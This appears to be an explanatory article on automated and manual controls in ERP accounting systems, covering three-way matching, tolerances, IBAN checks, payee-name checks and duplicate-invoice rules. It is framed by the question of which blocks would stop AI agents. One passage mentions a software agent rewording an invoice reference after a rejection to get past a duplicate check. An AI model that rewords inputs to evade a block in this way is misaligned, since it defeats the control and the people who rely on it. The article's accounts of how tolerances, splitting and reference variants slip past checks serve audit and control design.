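# Automated and manual controls in enterprise accounting systems, and which automated blocks hold for AI agents

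## Automated and manual controls in a company's accounting system

A company's accounts are built from many small records of orders, deliveries, invoices and payments. Most sizeable companies keep these records in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that runs purchasing, sales, stock and accounting on one shared set of data. SAP, Oracle and Microsoft sell the best-known systems. Sharing the data saves a lot of retyping, but it also means that when a warehouse clerk records a delivery, the accounts change immediately. A mistake or fraud at one step can therefore lead to a wrong payment or a wrong figure in the annual report.

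Companies guard against this with internal controls, the rules and routines that prevent or detect errors and fraud. The ERP system applies some of them automatically. For example, it compares a supplier's invoice with the order and holds the invoice if the prices differ. Others need a person, such as a manager who approves a purchase request or sends it back. Most processes combine the two, as the following examples of a purchase and a sale show.

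### One purchase, from order to payment

To understand a company, auditors pick a transaction and trace it from its origin to the financial records, using the documents and systems that the staff use. They call this a walkthrough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the audit standards for US listed companies. Its standard on internal control, *AS 2201*, states that a walkthrough will frequently be the most effective way to find the points where a misstatement could arise.

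Suppose a manufacturer needs 400 pump seals at $50 each, an order of $20,000. The figures are illustrative; the steps are the usual ones.

1. **Request.** An engineer enters a purchase requisition, an internal request to buy. The system can reject it if a required field is empty or the part number does not exist. The engineer's manager can turn it down because the plant already has seals on the shelf.
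2. **Order.** A buyer turns the requisition into a purchase order, the document that goes to the supplier. The supplier must already have an entry in the master data, the standing records of suppliers, customers, prices and bank accounts. If the buyer may commit only $10,000 alone, the system withholds the order until someone with a higher limit approves it, and that person can ask why the company is using this supplier at all.
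3. **Delivery.** A warehouse clerk counts the seals, finds 380, and records that number as received. The clerk can send back a damaged or wrong delivery. The accounts already change here: stock rises by $19,000, and so does a liability for goods that the supplier has not yet billed.
4. **Invoice.** The supplier bills for 400 seals at $52, or $20,800. The system compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, a check known as the three-way match. The price is 4% too high and the quantity is 20 too many. If either difference exceeds the tolerance, meaning the difference that the company has chosen to accept, the system records the invoice but adds a payment block, a flag that keeps it from being paid.
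5. **Clearing the block.** The buyer rings the supplier. Either the supplier issues a credit for the difference, or the buyer accepts the new price and an authorised employee releases the block.
6. **Payment.** On a set day the system gathers the invoices that are due and unblocked into a list of proposed payments. A treasury employee reads the list and strikes out anything odd, and a second person approves the file that goes to the bank.

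The supplier billed $20,800, but the company owes $19,000. The match at step 4 caught the $1,800 difference, but only because someone had counted the seals. If the clerk had copied 400 from the delivery note instead, the quantities would have agreed, and with the right price on the invoice the company would have paid $1,000 for seals it never received. Automated checks compare records, many of which people create.

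### One sale, from order to cash

A company making a purchase risks paying too much, paying twice, or paying the wrong party. When it sells on credit, it ships the goods before it is paid, and it risks never collecting the money or recording revenue that does not exist.

A customer orders $30,000 worth of pumps. The sales clerk enters the order, and the system fills in the price from the master data. If the clerk types in a large discount, the system can flag it. The system then checks the customer's credit. The customer already owes $85,000, so the new order would bring the total to $115,000, which is over the $100,000 credit limit, and the system holds the order. A credit manager looks at how promptly the customer has paid in the past, then releases the order, asks for money up front or refuses the order.

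Once the order is released, the warehouse ships the pumps and records the quantity shipped. A system set to forbid negative stock will not release more pumps than its records show in stock. Billing usually copies the quantities from the shipping record, so the invoice reflects what was shipped, even if that differs from the order. This control also depends on the person at the loading dock recording the shipment correctly.

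Then the customer pays, say $29,500. The system reads the bank statement and finds the open invoice by its number, but the amounts don't match. An employee has to decide whether to chase the missing $500 or write it off. Companies usually require a second approval for write-offs, because a clerk who handles incoming payments and can also cancel debts could steal a customer's payment and write off the debt.

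### Automated, manual and IT-dependent manual controls

An **automated control** is a check that the software performs by fixed rule on every transaction it is set to cover, such as the three-way match on the seal invoice. A **manual control** is a check that a person performs, like the clerk's count in the warehouse. An **IT-dependent manual control** is a person's check that relies on a report or screen from the system. The standard example is the treasury employee's review of the payment list, which can fail if the employee skims the list or if the list is wrong. Even a careful reviewer cannot strike out a payment that the list omits.

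The US government's auditors use nearly the same categories under different names. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, publishes the Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual with the council of federal inspectors general. The June 2026 edition has three types of information system control. Application controls are the automated ones, built directly into the application software to govern input, processing and output. People perform user controls while interacting with a system, and GAO counts these as information system controls only if their effectiveness depends on the system's processing. That includes the payment review but not the warehouse count, which is done with a pencil. General controls protect the systems as a whole.

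GAO sets the same three goals for application and user controls. Completeness means that the records include everything they should, such as a liability for seals that arrived without an invoice. Accuracy means that the amounts and timing are correct, so the $52 price is an accuracy problem. Validity means that the recorded event happened, concerns the company and followed the prescribed procedure, so a bill for 20 undelivered seals is a validity problem.

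Controls also differ in when they act. The PCAOB calls a control preventive if it is meant to keep an error or fraud from occurring, and detective if it is meant to find one that has already occurred. The payment block is preventive, while a monthly comparison of the bank statement with the company's own cash records is detective because it happens after the money has left the account. Either kind can be automated or manual, and the PCAOB notes that effective internal control often combines preventive and detective controls.

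### Hard blocks, soft warnings and settings

"The system checks the price" can mean either a hard block or a soft warning. A **hard block** rejects or holds a transaction until a stated condition is met. A **soft warning** shows a message that the user can dismiss and continue. With a soft warning, the invoice clerk who enters $52 sees that the price differs from the order but can continue by pressing a key, and nothing holds the payment.

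GAO's glossary describes a similar contrast in access control software. The same product can be set to deny any action the user is not expressly authorized to take, to allow the action with a warning, or to allow every action regardless of authorization.

The name of a control seldom shows whether it is a block or a warning. eCampusOntario's *Evaluating Application Controls Effectiveness Through Testing*, a textbook chapter for information systems auditors, lists "error prompts" that alert users to incorrect entries and "processing limits" that set thresholds for transactions. An error prompt could be either a block or a warning. For processing limits, the chapter proposes a test that avoids relying on the name, in which the auditor enters a transaction that exceeds the limit and sees whether the system enforces it.

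The strength of a hard block depends on the condition that lifts it. Some conditions are facts about the transaction, such as an invoice price within 2% of the order price. Others are actions by a person, such as an authorised employee pressing "release". Either a credit from the supplier or an employee's click can lift the payment block on the seals. GAO uses the word "override" for a decision by management or operating staff to bypass established controls so that a transaction the system would otherwise reject goes through. An automated block with a manual release is an automated control followed by a manual one. If the employee releases everything without checking, the company loses most of the protection even though the block still delays transactions.

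Few blocks are "hard-coded", though people in the trade often describe them that way. A check is fixed in **program code** when nobody can change it without rewriting the program. The usual example is the rule that the debits and credits of an accounting entry must be equal. Most of the checks in the two stories above depend on **configuration**, the settings that decide whether and how a check runs. A company typically chooses whether the three-way match applies to a given kind of purchase, how large the tolerance is, and often whether a failure produces a block or a warning. GAO calls a value like the 2% tolerance a parameter and describes parameters as a way to customise programs. In the textbook's example of a configuration test, the auditor examines the parameters of the three-way match and traces one transaction through it.

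A block's strength also depends partly on factors outside the configuration, such as who can edit the data it checks. The $100,000 credit limit is an entry in the customer's master record. Anyone who can edit that record can raise the limit to $200,000, and the credit check, still working as designed, will then pass the order.

Checks written into program code and checks controlled by settings differ in who can switch them off and how fast. Changing code takes a programmer and, in a well-run company, a round of testing. An administrator with the right permission may need a minute to change a tolerance. So when a system blocks an invoice, an observer can conclude at most that the check was on for that kind of purchase, at that tolerance, on that day.

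### The controls behind the controls

IT general controls are meant to keep that conclusion valid over time. They govern who can change programs, settings and data, and how the systems are run. The IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004), a guide for company managers, groups them into four categories from the PCAOB's first standard on internal control: program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data.

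An administrator could raise the price tolerance from 2% to 20% at noon, let one inflated invoice through and restore the 2% limit at one o'clock. The three-way match would have worked as configured throughout, and the failure, if any, would be in the control over changes to settings. GAO expects companies and agencies to authorise, document and test changes to their systems and to have someone independent review them. To get around that routine, the administrator would need an accomplice or a gap in it. Without sound general controls, an automated check that works at year end may have been ineffective earlier in the year.

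**Segregation of duties** means dividing a process so that no one person can start, approve and record the same transaction. In the purchase, an employee who could create a supplier, enter an invoice from it and release the payment could invent a company and pay it. ERP systems enforce the division through permissions, so the account that enters invoices lacks the right to release them. The same principle applies to the people who maintain the system. GAO gives the example of a programmer, who should not be able to write, test and approve a program change alone.

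Two people acting together can still defeat segregation of duties, and small companies may not have enough staff to divide the work. The PCAOB accepts that a smaller company may use alternative controls in that case, and tells the auditor to evaluate whether those controls work.

### Why listed companies must assess their controls

US law requires listed companies to have these controls. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a run of corporate accounting scandals. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. The IT Governance Institute stresses that management must judge whether the controls work as well as have adequate ones in place.

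The PCAOB defines internal control over financial reporting as a process, designed by or under the supervision of the company's top executive and finance officers, that gives reasonable assurance that the company's financial statements are reliable. This process includes keeping accurate records, making payments only with proper authorisation, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of the company's assets. The assurance is deliberately limited to "reasonable" because, according to the standard, collusion and management override can get around any such process. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change the standard's planning paragraph and add a new one, but leave these definitions unchanged.

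The most important test is whether the company has a material weakness, which is a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. If there is even one, neither management nor the auditor can call the company's controls effective, even if no figure was wrong. A tolerance that anyone in the finance department can change could be a material weakness if the invoices it applies to are large enough, even in a year when nobody changed it.

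Section 404(b) requires larger companies to have an independent outside auditor examine their controls under the PCAOB's standard, in addition to management's own review. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026), the requirement applies to "large accelerated" and "accelerated" filers, the larger of the size classes used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). "Emerging growth" companies, which are fairly new to the market, are exempt.

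That group may soon shrink a great deal. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed raising the threshold for large accelerated filers from $700 million to $2 billion in public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), a company would have to exceed the new figure for two consecutive years to qualify, and all other companies would be exempt from the auditor's attestation. Section 404 would then require only management's own assessment from the exempt companies. In a comment letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev wrote that about 81% of the domestic companies the agency had analysed would be exempt by default. Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes adopting the proposal in its current form. The SEC had not adopted it by the end of October 2026.

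### Two questions

PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, now part of AS 2110, requires auditors who examine controls to understand how far a company relies on manual and on automated controls, and which IT general controls the automated ones need in order to work. Under AS 2201, an automated control generally carries less risk than a manual one if the general controls behind it are effective, and auditors need less evidence for a lower-risk control. The first question is therefore why auditors trust automated controls more than manual ones, and whether the record of failures supports that trust.

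The other question is which of the blocks in these two stories would still stop a software agent, a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps in other systems. GAO already defines a user as an "individual or system process authorized to access an information system", and companies have begun to give agents such access. An agent can enter the invoice for the seals, receive the price warning and ask for the release.

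## Field validation and duplicate-invoice checks

Before an ERP system compares the pump-seal invoice with the order or the delivery, it checks the entry itself. Field validation checks whether each field holds a usable value, and the duplicate check tests whether the company has already recorded the same invoice. Both work well against typing mistakes and exact repeats, which they were designed to catch, but much less well against anything that looks like a new, correctly typed entry.

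### Required fields, formats and look-ups

The simplest rule is that a field must not be empty. An ERP system will not post a supplier invoice (record it in the accounts) without a supplier, because the accounts could not then show whom the company owes. For many other fields, the company decides how strict to be. In Dynamics AX 2012, an older Microsoft product, a company in Italy can choose whether an invoice without a document date produces no message, a warning or an error, according to Microsoft's *Accounts payable parameters (form)*.

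A required field forces people to enter something, but it doesn't check that the entry is correct. A clerk who lacks the information can type a full stop or a row of nines and move on.

A format check compares an entry with a pattern, and a range check compares it with a pair of limits. A date field rejects 31 February, and an amount field rejects letters. In AX 2012, the document date cannot be later than the posting date, when the invoice enters the accounts. A quantity limit of 10,000 would stop a clerk from entering 400,000 seals, but not from entering 4,000 instead of 400.

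A look-up compares the entry with the master data. The system accepts a supplier number only if a supplier with that number exists, so an invented number fails. If suppliers 10045 and 10054 both exist, a clerk who swaps the last two digits enters a valid number for the wrong supplier, and the system accepts it. A look-up also does not catch bad entries in the master data. Once somebody has set up a fictitious supplier, every invoice from that supplier passes the check.

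Some checks compare fields with each other. Microsoft Dynamics 365 can compare the invoice total the clerk registers with the total it calculates from the lines, and block submission for approval if they differ. According to Microsoft's *Vendor invoices overview*, the company has to turn on two settings for this, one in the list of available features and one in the parameters for supplier invoices. If either is off, the clerk can submit the invoice with the wrong total.

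### Closed periods and balanced entries

Finance departments close the books at the end of each month. After they close March, the system refuses any entry with a March posting date, so the figures that managers and investors have already seen don't change. A clerk who finds a March invoice in April has to post it in April or ask someone to reopen March. Companies normally let only a few people in finance reopen a month, and those people can easily do it by changing settings.

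The rule that debits equal credits is built more deeply into the software. Accounting entries have at least two sides. When the clerk recorded the 380 seals, the increase in stock was a $19,000 debit and the increase in the liability was a matching credit. The system will not post an entry with $19,000 on one side and $1,900 on the other, and no manager can approve it as an exception. In routine transactions the system works out the second side itself, so the rule mostly catches mistakes in journal entries, which accountants write line by line.

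The rule that debits must equal credits is probably the strongest block in the system, but it rules out surprisingly little, because accounts can be arithmetically consistent and still false. An entry balances even if an accountant charges a repair to stock, or if a clerk types $91,000 instead of $19,000 and the system copies the wrong amount to both sides. A sale that never happened also balances, with a debit to accounts receivable and a credit to revenue. An invoice recorded twice produces two balanced entries.

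### The check digits in a bank account number

Field validation works best on bank account numbers. Most European countries and many others use the International Bank Account Number (IBAN), which has at most 34 characters. It starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, followed by the domestic bank and account number. The bank calculates the check digits from the rest of the number, so any system that receives an IBAN can repeat the calculation and check that the digits match.

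Take the standard British example, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32.

1. Check that the length is right for the country. A British IBAN has 22 characters, and this one does.
2. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
3. Replace each letter with a number, counting A as 10, B as 11 and so on up to Z as 35. W becomes 32, E 14, S 28, T 29, G 16 and B 11. The result is 3214282912345698765432161182.
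4. Divide by 97 and keep the remainder. A valid IBAN leaves 1.

A 28-digit number does not fit on a pocket calculator, but you can divide it by 97 in pieces. The first nine digits, 321428291, leave a remainder of 70. Putting 70 in front of the next seven digits gives 702345698, which leaves 29. Putting 29 in front of the next seven gives 297654321, which leaves 24. Putting 24 in front of the last five gives 2461182. Since 97 × 25,373 is 2,461,181, the remainder is 1 and the IBAN passes.

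The bank calculated the 82 by running the same sum with 00 in place of the check digits and subtracting the remainder, 16, from 98.

The method catches every mistyped single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits. Changing one digit changes the long number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, and swapping two neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times their difference, times a power of ten. Because 97 is prime and divides none of these factors, the remainder has to change. If a clerk types the account number as 98765423 instead of 98765432, the remainder is 49, and the system rejects the IBAN.

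Two or more errors can cancel each other out. Adding a multiple of 97 leaves the remainder unchanged, so GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7655 29, whose account number is 97 higher, passes with the same check digits. A random string of the right length has about one chance in 97 of passing. The check catches all of the most common typing mistakes and lets few others through.

Check digits do not stop a fraudster who supplies a valid IBAN. In a common type of invoice fraud, someone writes to the company in the seal supplier's name, announces a change of bank and gives a new IBAN. The account is real and the fraudster's bank calculated its check digits, so the remainder is 1. The check shows that the number is well formed, but not whose account it is or even whether the account exists.

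### Payee-name checks by banks

The account holder's bank has that information, and in recent years regulators in Europe have required banks to share a little of it. In the UK scheme, Confirmation of Payee, the payer enters a name, a sort code (the number that identifies the bank branch) and an account number when making a payment, and the service checks whether the name matches the account.

In 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the UK's largest retail banks to introduce Confirmation of Payee by March 2020, and later extended the order to smaller firms, with deadlines in October 2023 and October 2024. Its *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) reported that over 320 organisations offered the check and that over 2 million checks were made a day. More than 99% of organisations that send payments over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, offered it. Bank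 of Ireland's UK business missed its deadline by 14 months. According to Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline*, that left £6.9 billion of payments and more than 1.14 million new payees without the check.

The regulator's order for the smaller firms was due to expire on 1 November 2026. In July 2026 the regulator proposed removing that date and asked whether the order should also cover firms that offer the check voluntarily, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR publishes consultation on Specific Direction 17* (2026).

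The European Union made a similar check compulsory for banks in the euro area from 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries outside the euro have until 9 July 2027. Before the change, EU law treated the account number as the only test of whether a bank had paid the right party, and banks had no duty to look at the name. Now the payer's bank must compare the two after the payer enters them and before the payer can authorise the payment, at no charge. SEPAmail's *IPR (Instant Payment Regulation)* sets out the four possible results:

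- **Match.** The name fits the account.
- **Almost match.** The bank shows the payer the account holder's actual name, so that the payer can judge whether "Mueller Dichtungen" and "Müller Dichtungen GmbH" are the same firm.
- **No match.** The bank warns that the money may go to an account that the intended payee does not hold.
- **Check not possible.** The bank gives the reason.

The EU's name check is a soft warning by law, because the regulation requires banks to let the payer authorise the transfer whatever the result. A bank that performed the check correctly is not liable if the payer goes ahead and the money reaches the wrong account, but a bank that failed to perform it must refund the payer if that failure caused the error.

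The gap is larger for companies, because a business that submits many payment orders together as a package may opt out of the check, and accounting departments normally pay suppliers this way. The company with the fraudulent IBAN in its master data would get a "no match" if a treasury employee entered that one payment on the bank's website. If the company has opted out and sends the same payment in a file with 300 others, no warning appears. The company can opt back in at any time, but someone then has to deal with the mismatches, many of them harmless because supplier invoices often show a trading name that differs from the legal name.

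It is hard to tell how much fraud the checks have prevented. The British figures count firms and checks, not how many payers saw a warning and stopped. After the first year of the EU rule, IT Finanzmagazin's *Ein Jahr Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (2026) asked whether the check had burdened banks and their customers more than it protected them, and singled out mismatches as a problem. Cross-border payments are also harder to check because each country builds its own systems. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) describes Europe as ahead and the American plans as still forming.

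Even a perfect name check would miss some frauds. A fraudster can register a company with nearly the same name as the supplier and open an account for it. A dishonest employee can set up a fictitious supplier under the account holder's real name, so the names match.

### SAP's duplicate-invoice rule

Suppliers often send the same invoice twice, for example by emailing a PDF and posting a paper copy, or they send a reminder that a clerk mistakes for a new bill. The duplicate check compares each new invoice with those already in the system.

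1. **The supplier's record.** The system looks for a tick in a box called "Check Double Invoice" on the supplier's master record. Without the tick it performs no duplicate check for that supplier. As SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* explains, the company has to set this for each supplier individually.
2. **The search.** According to the help page SAP's *Check for Duplication of Invoice Entry*, written for an older release, the system first searches the accounting documents. It then searches the invoice-verification part of the software, where it looks only at invoices that contain errors or that are waiting for the system to verify them in the background.
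3. **The comparison.** The system compares a set of fields: the company within the group, the supplier, the currency, the invoice date and the reference, which is the supplier's own invoice number. If the clerk leaves the reference blank, the accounting check compares the amount instead.
4. **The result.** If it finds a match, the system issues an error (a hard block) or a soft warning. The company chooses which, and it can also switch the message off.

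In step 3, the system reports a duplicate only if all the configured fields match. A customer asked for a warning whenever the supplier and any one of the date, amount or number matched. SAP's *Change Duplicate Invoice Check From AND to OR Condition For Supplier Invoices* states that the software has no such option and suggests that the customer submit a feature request.

When a duplicate check requires all compared fields to match, each added field makes it catch fewer duplicates, because a true duplicate has one more way to differ from the original. Many administrators expect the opposite. SAP's older help page notes that the system is more likely to find a duplicate when it checks fewer fields. In *Invoice Number Duplicates*, a thread on the user forum of the software company Blackbaud, someone complains that the system keeps accepting repeated invoice numbers whatever the settings. The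 reply recommends removing fields such as the date and the description, because a single different character in a description lets the repeat through.

SAP's documents disagree about whether the duplicate check compares amounts. The article on the all-of rule lists the supplier, currency and gross amount as fields that the system always compares and nobody can switch off. SAP's *Duplicate invoice error when re-uploading invoices after credit memo cancellation*, about the same cloud product, states that the amount is not a standard key field, by design. The error message, which Michael Management reproduces in *Check if invoice already entered under journal entry*, includes the amount among six matching fields. If a supplier sends a $19,000 invoice twice and a clerk types $19,900 the second time, a system that compares amounts will miss the duplicate, while one that ignores them will catch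 it.

SAP's documents also differ on cancelled invoices. The article on re-uploading includes them in the search, while *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* leaves them out. This may depend on how the user cancelled them, since an invoice offset with a credit note remains in the records. It makes sense for a company or its auditor to enter the same invoice twice in a test copy of the system, varying one field at a time.

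When customers ask SAP why a duplicate invoice got through, the cause is often a missing setting. SAP's *Duplicate Supplier Invoice via Ariba not blocked* describes a company that recorded an invoice in its main system and then received the same invoice through Ariba, SAP's purchasing network. The company had enabled the duplicate check on the reference number but had not configured the messages that the check triggers, and staff approved both invoices for the one delivery. Other settings also narrow the check. It ignores invoices posted before the company switched it on, normally skips credit notes, and in the standard cloud product does not cover invoices that arrive through automated interfaces.

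When a user uploads a batch of invoices from a spreadsheet, SAP applies one rule to repeats within the batch and another to repeats of invoices already posted. According to SAP's *"You have duplicate invoices in your worklist"*, the company can reduce the second rule to a warning, but the first always produces an error. The only way to turn off that error is to clear the duplicate-check box on the supplier's record, which can also disable the other duplicate checks because step 1 depends on the same box.

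### INV-1001 and INV1001

Suppose the supplier corrects its bill for the pump seals to $19,000 and emails it to the company, and a paper copy arrives two days later. One clerk enters the emailed bill, and another enters the paper copy but leaves the hyphen out of the invoice number.

| Field | First entry | Second entry | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Pump manufacturer | Pump manufacturer | Yes |
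| Supplier | 10045 | 10045 | Yes |
| Currency | USD | USD | Yes |
| Invoice date | 3 March | 3 March | Yes |
| Amount | $19,000 | $19,000 | Yes |
| Reference | INV-1001 | INV1001 | No |

Anyone who saw the two invoices side by side would suspect a duplicate. But the references differ as strings of characters, so the all-of condition fails and both invoices post without an error or warning. The three-way match may still stop the second one if it refers to an order and the company has already been billed for everything delivered. Invoices for rent or legal advice often have no order, so the duplicate check may be the only control.

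A small change to the reference is enough to get an invoice past SAP's duplicate check. When an SAP customer cancels an invoice and tries to enter a corrected version, the system reports a duplicate. SAP recommends adding a suffix such as "-CORR" or "-2" to the reference, so that the system treats the upload as a different document. This is a reasonable fix for a legitimate correction, but it works just as well for a clerk who is tired of the error message or a software agent that rewords a reference after a rejection.

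New York State's financial system requires a unique number for each invoice. A clerk who enters a repeated number for a paper invoice cannot continue until the number is unique, and the system sends a repeated electronic invoice back to the supplier. But an agency sometimes has to pay one invoice in two parts, for example when half the goods arrive late. In that case, the New York Office of the State Comptroller tells agencies to enter the second payment for invoice 123 as "123-2". It also requires them to have a process that ensures each payment covers only items they have received and have not already paid for. The duplicate check is technically a hard block, but a user can satisfy it by adding a suffix to the invoice number, so the agency's own process has to stop an improper "123-2".

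References can also differ in ways that people don't notice on the screen. In SAP Business ByDesign, a product for smaller companies, an apostrophe or other special character at the start of the invoice number defeats the check, according to SAP's *System Failed to Show the Duplicate Exception*. In *Unique invoice identity spaces*, a user of the ERP system IFS reports that a space before or after the number does the same. An invoice-processing add-on to SAP treated "inv1001" and "INV1001" as different because one part of the software kept lower-case letters and another converted them to capitals.

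Duplicate checks can also miss invoices whose numbers match exactly. SAP's *Invoice Duplicate Check for Different Document Types* describes a failure when staff post one invoice number under two document types, the codes that classify accounting entries. SAP also acknowledges that two people who enter identical invoices at the same moment can both post them without a message, probably because each check runs before the other invoice is in the records. And because the check always compares suppliers, a supplier with two master records, perhaps after a merger or a careless set-up, can have every invoice paid once under each.

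### The same check in other products

Microsoft's rule is simpler than SAP's. AX 2012 compares invoice numbers for each supplier and offers four responses to a repeat: reject it, reject it only within the same fiscal year, accept it, or accept it with a warning icon. The fiscal-year option suits suppliers that restart their numbering every January. In Dynamics 365, a company can also keep an invoice with a repeated number from going to the approver if it has chosen the "reject" option and turned on the feature. The date and amount do not have to match, so a clerk who misreads the date on the second copy will still get the alert. A missing hyphen causes the same problem as in SAP.

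Oracle offers an additional check that ignores the invoice number and compares the supplier, invoice type, amount, currency and date, so INV-1001 and INV1001 in the example above would count as duplicates. A company has to create and enable two entries in the system's look-up tables before the check runs, according to Oracle's *How can I find duplicate invoices without considering the invoice number*. SAP users can get something similar by removing the reference from the fields compared in invoice verification, so that the system compares the amount instead.

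These rules can flag genuine invoices as duplicates. A courier that makes two identical deliveries on one day may send two invoices with the same date and amount. If the rules also ignored the date, to catch mistyped dates, they would flag the rent every month.

Rules that check only the invoice number can also be too broad. Until 2026, Sage's construction software looked for a repeated number only within one building project. According to Sage's *Check duplicate invoice numbers across all active projects*, the software now will not save an invoice if the same number exists on any active project. This helps catch subcontractors who bill the same work to two projects. But low numbers are common, and if the rule ignores the supplier, a plumber's invoice 1001 will block an electrician's invoice with the same number.

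### Similarity matching and false alarms

To catch an invoice number re-entered in a different format, the software can convert letters to capitals and delete spaces and punctuation before running the ordinary exact comparison. "INV-1001", "inv 1001" and "INV1001" then all become INV1001. This cleaning takes little effort and rarely raises a false alarm, since suppliers seldom issue two invoices whose numbers differ only in a hyphen. It does not catch "INV-1001-2" or a number in which a clerk has typed the letter O for a zero.

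Deleting the letters as well reduces INV-1001 to 1001 and catches more variants, but it also reduces the same supplier's RENT-1001 to 1001, so two different invoices match. A system can go further and measure how different two references are, for example by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other. INV-1001 and INV-10O1 are one change apart, which looks like a typing error. But INV-1001 and INV-1002 are also one change apart, and an honest supplier may send them in consecutive months. For a cleaning contract with a fixed fee, the amounts match too, and only the date separates a genuine invoice from a mistyped repeat.

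A similarity rule therefore needs a threshold, and someone has to review what it flags. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common duplicates are. Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, 100 of them duplicates, and its rule catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of genuine invoices. The rule flags 90 duplicates and 999 genuine invoices, so about one flag in twelve is correct. If 1,000 of the invoices were duplicates, the same rule would flag 900 duplicates and 990 genuine invoices, and nearly half the flags would be correct. In the first case, a reviewer soon learns that most flagged invoices can be released.

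It therefore makes sense to keep the exact check as a hard block and use similarity only to send invoices to a person. An exact match on supplier, number, date and amount is almost always a duplicate, so a company can refuse it automatically. If the first company refused every invoice that a similarity rule flagged, it would hold up 999 legitimate bills a year and annoy many suppliers. The hard block is reliable because its condition is narrow, but that also means it misses INV1001.

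### How often companies pay twice

The threshold should be based on a known rate of duplicates, but the public evidence for that rate is poor. SAP's support articles and New York's rules explain in detail how a duplicate gets through, but don't include a count of how many do.

Many commonly quoted duplicate-payment rates come from recovery firms, which companies hire to search old payments for money they can reclaim. These firms often keep a share of what they find, and they have a commercial interest in reporting a high rate. Companies are also more likely to hire one if they already suspect a problem, so the figures may be accurate for the firms' clients but are a weak basis for estimating rates at other companies.

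Audit bodies have less reason to exaggerate, but they usually count something broader than duplicates. US federal law treats a duplicate payment as one kind of improper payment, along with payments to ineligible recipients and payments for goods never received. A government total for improper payments may therefore be very large without showing how many were duplicates. Government auditors also examine public bodies, whose purchasing rules and software differ from those of a private manufacturer, so a careful count from one state's agencies would be reliable only for those agencies.

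The duplicate check also cannot measure its own misses. Its log lists only the repeats it caught and its false alarms, while the duplicates it missed, which are the ones that cost money, are recorded as ordinary paid invoices. To estimate its own rate of duplicate payments, a company has to compare a past year's payments under a much looser rule than the live one and check every match against the original documents. Dividing the confirmed duplicates by all payments gives a minimum rate, because the looser rule will also miss some. Suppliers' account statements can help find these, since a supplier that was paid twice will often show the surplus as a credit.

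Even a rough estimate of the duplicate rate is useful. For a company that pays suppliers $200 million a year, a duplicate rate of 0.05% by value means a loss of $100,000 before any recoveries, and a rate of 0.5% means $1 million. The smaller loss might not justify a full-time reviewer for similarity alarms, but the larger one would justify several.

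## Three-way match of order, receipt and invoice

The three-way match compares an invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt (the warehouse's record of what arrived), rather than with other invoices as the duplicate check does. The supplier writes neither record. Workday, which makes finance software, describes the three-way match as the most common matching method and the one most companies use to decide whether a debt is valid.

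### The comparison step by step

The system runs the match on each line of an invoice. *Entering Invoices with Variances*, a lesson in SAP's training course, describes SAP's procedure as follows.

1. The clerk enters the invoice against an order. The system proposes a price and quantity from its own records, and the clerk overwrites them where the invoice differs.
2. The system divides the billed amount by the billed quantity and compares the result with the price on the order.
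3. It subtracts the quantity already invoiced from the quantity delivered, and compares the billed quantity with what is left.
4. It compares each difference with the tolerances that the company has set. If the difference is within them, the system accepts the line without a message. If not, the clerk sees a message but can still post the invoice.
5. If a difference exceeds the upper limit, the system posts the invoice with a payment block. The block covers the whole invoice, even if only one line in forty is wrong.
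6. Someone releases the block in a separate step, and only then can the company pay.

To compare a difference with a limit in dollars, the system first turns it into an amount of money:

- Price variance = billed quantity × (billed price − order price)
- Quantity variance = order price × (billed quantity − (delivered quantity − quantity already invoiced))

The quantity formula subtracts the units already invoiced, so a supplier can bill in instalments. If the warehouse has received 90 bearings and an earlier invoice covered 60 of them, the supplier can bill for 30 more.

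Suppose a company orders 100 bearings at $50 each. The warehouse receives 90, and the supplier bills for 100 at $53.

| Record | Quantity | Unit price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Goods receipt | 90 | (order price) | $4,500 |
| Invoice | 100 | $53 | $5,300 |

The price variance is 100 × $3 = $300, or 6% of the order price. The quantity variance is $50 × 10 = $500. They total $800, the difference between the $5,300 billed and the $4,500 owed. The two variances do not overlap, because the price variance applies the extra $3 to every billed unit and the quantity variance values the missing units at the order price.

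Suppose the company accepts price differences of up to $10 and up to 10%. The 6% difference is within the percentage limit, but the $300 difference exceeds the $10 limit. SAP blocks the invoice if either limit fails, so the price difference alone would hold the payment. The quantity variance would fail both limits if the company applied the same figures to quantity, since 10 extra units on an expected 90 is 11%.

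### What the two limits are for

With limits of $10 and 10%, the percentage limit is tighter only on lines worth less than $100. On a $5,000 line, the $10 limit allows a difference of just 0.2%. The percentage limit is still useful because without it a supplier could get around the dollar limit by splitting the bill.

The system calculates the price variance separately for each invoice line. If the supplier bills the bearings three at a time, each invoice is $9 too high and stays within the $10 limit. The supplier can collect the whole $300 with 33 such invoices and a last one for a single bearing. Each invoice is still 6% too high, so a 5% limit would block them all, but the 10% limit in the example blocks none. Splitting invoices doesn't help a supplier who bills for missing goods, because the quantity formula includes everything already invoiced on the order line.

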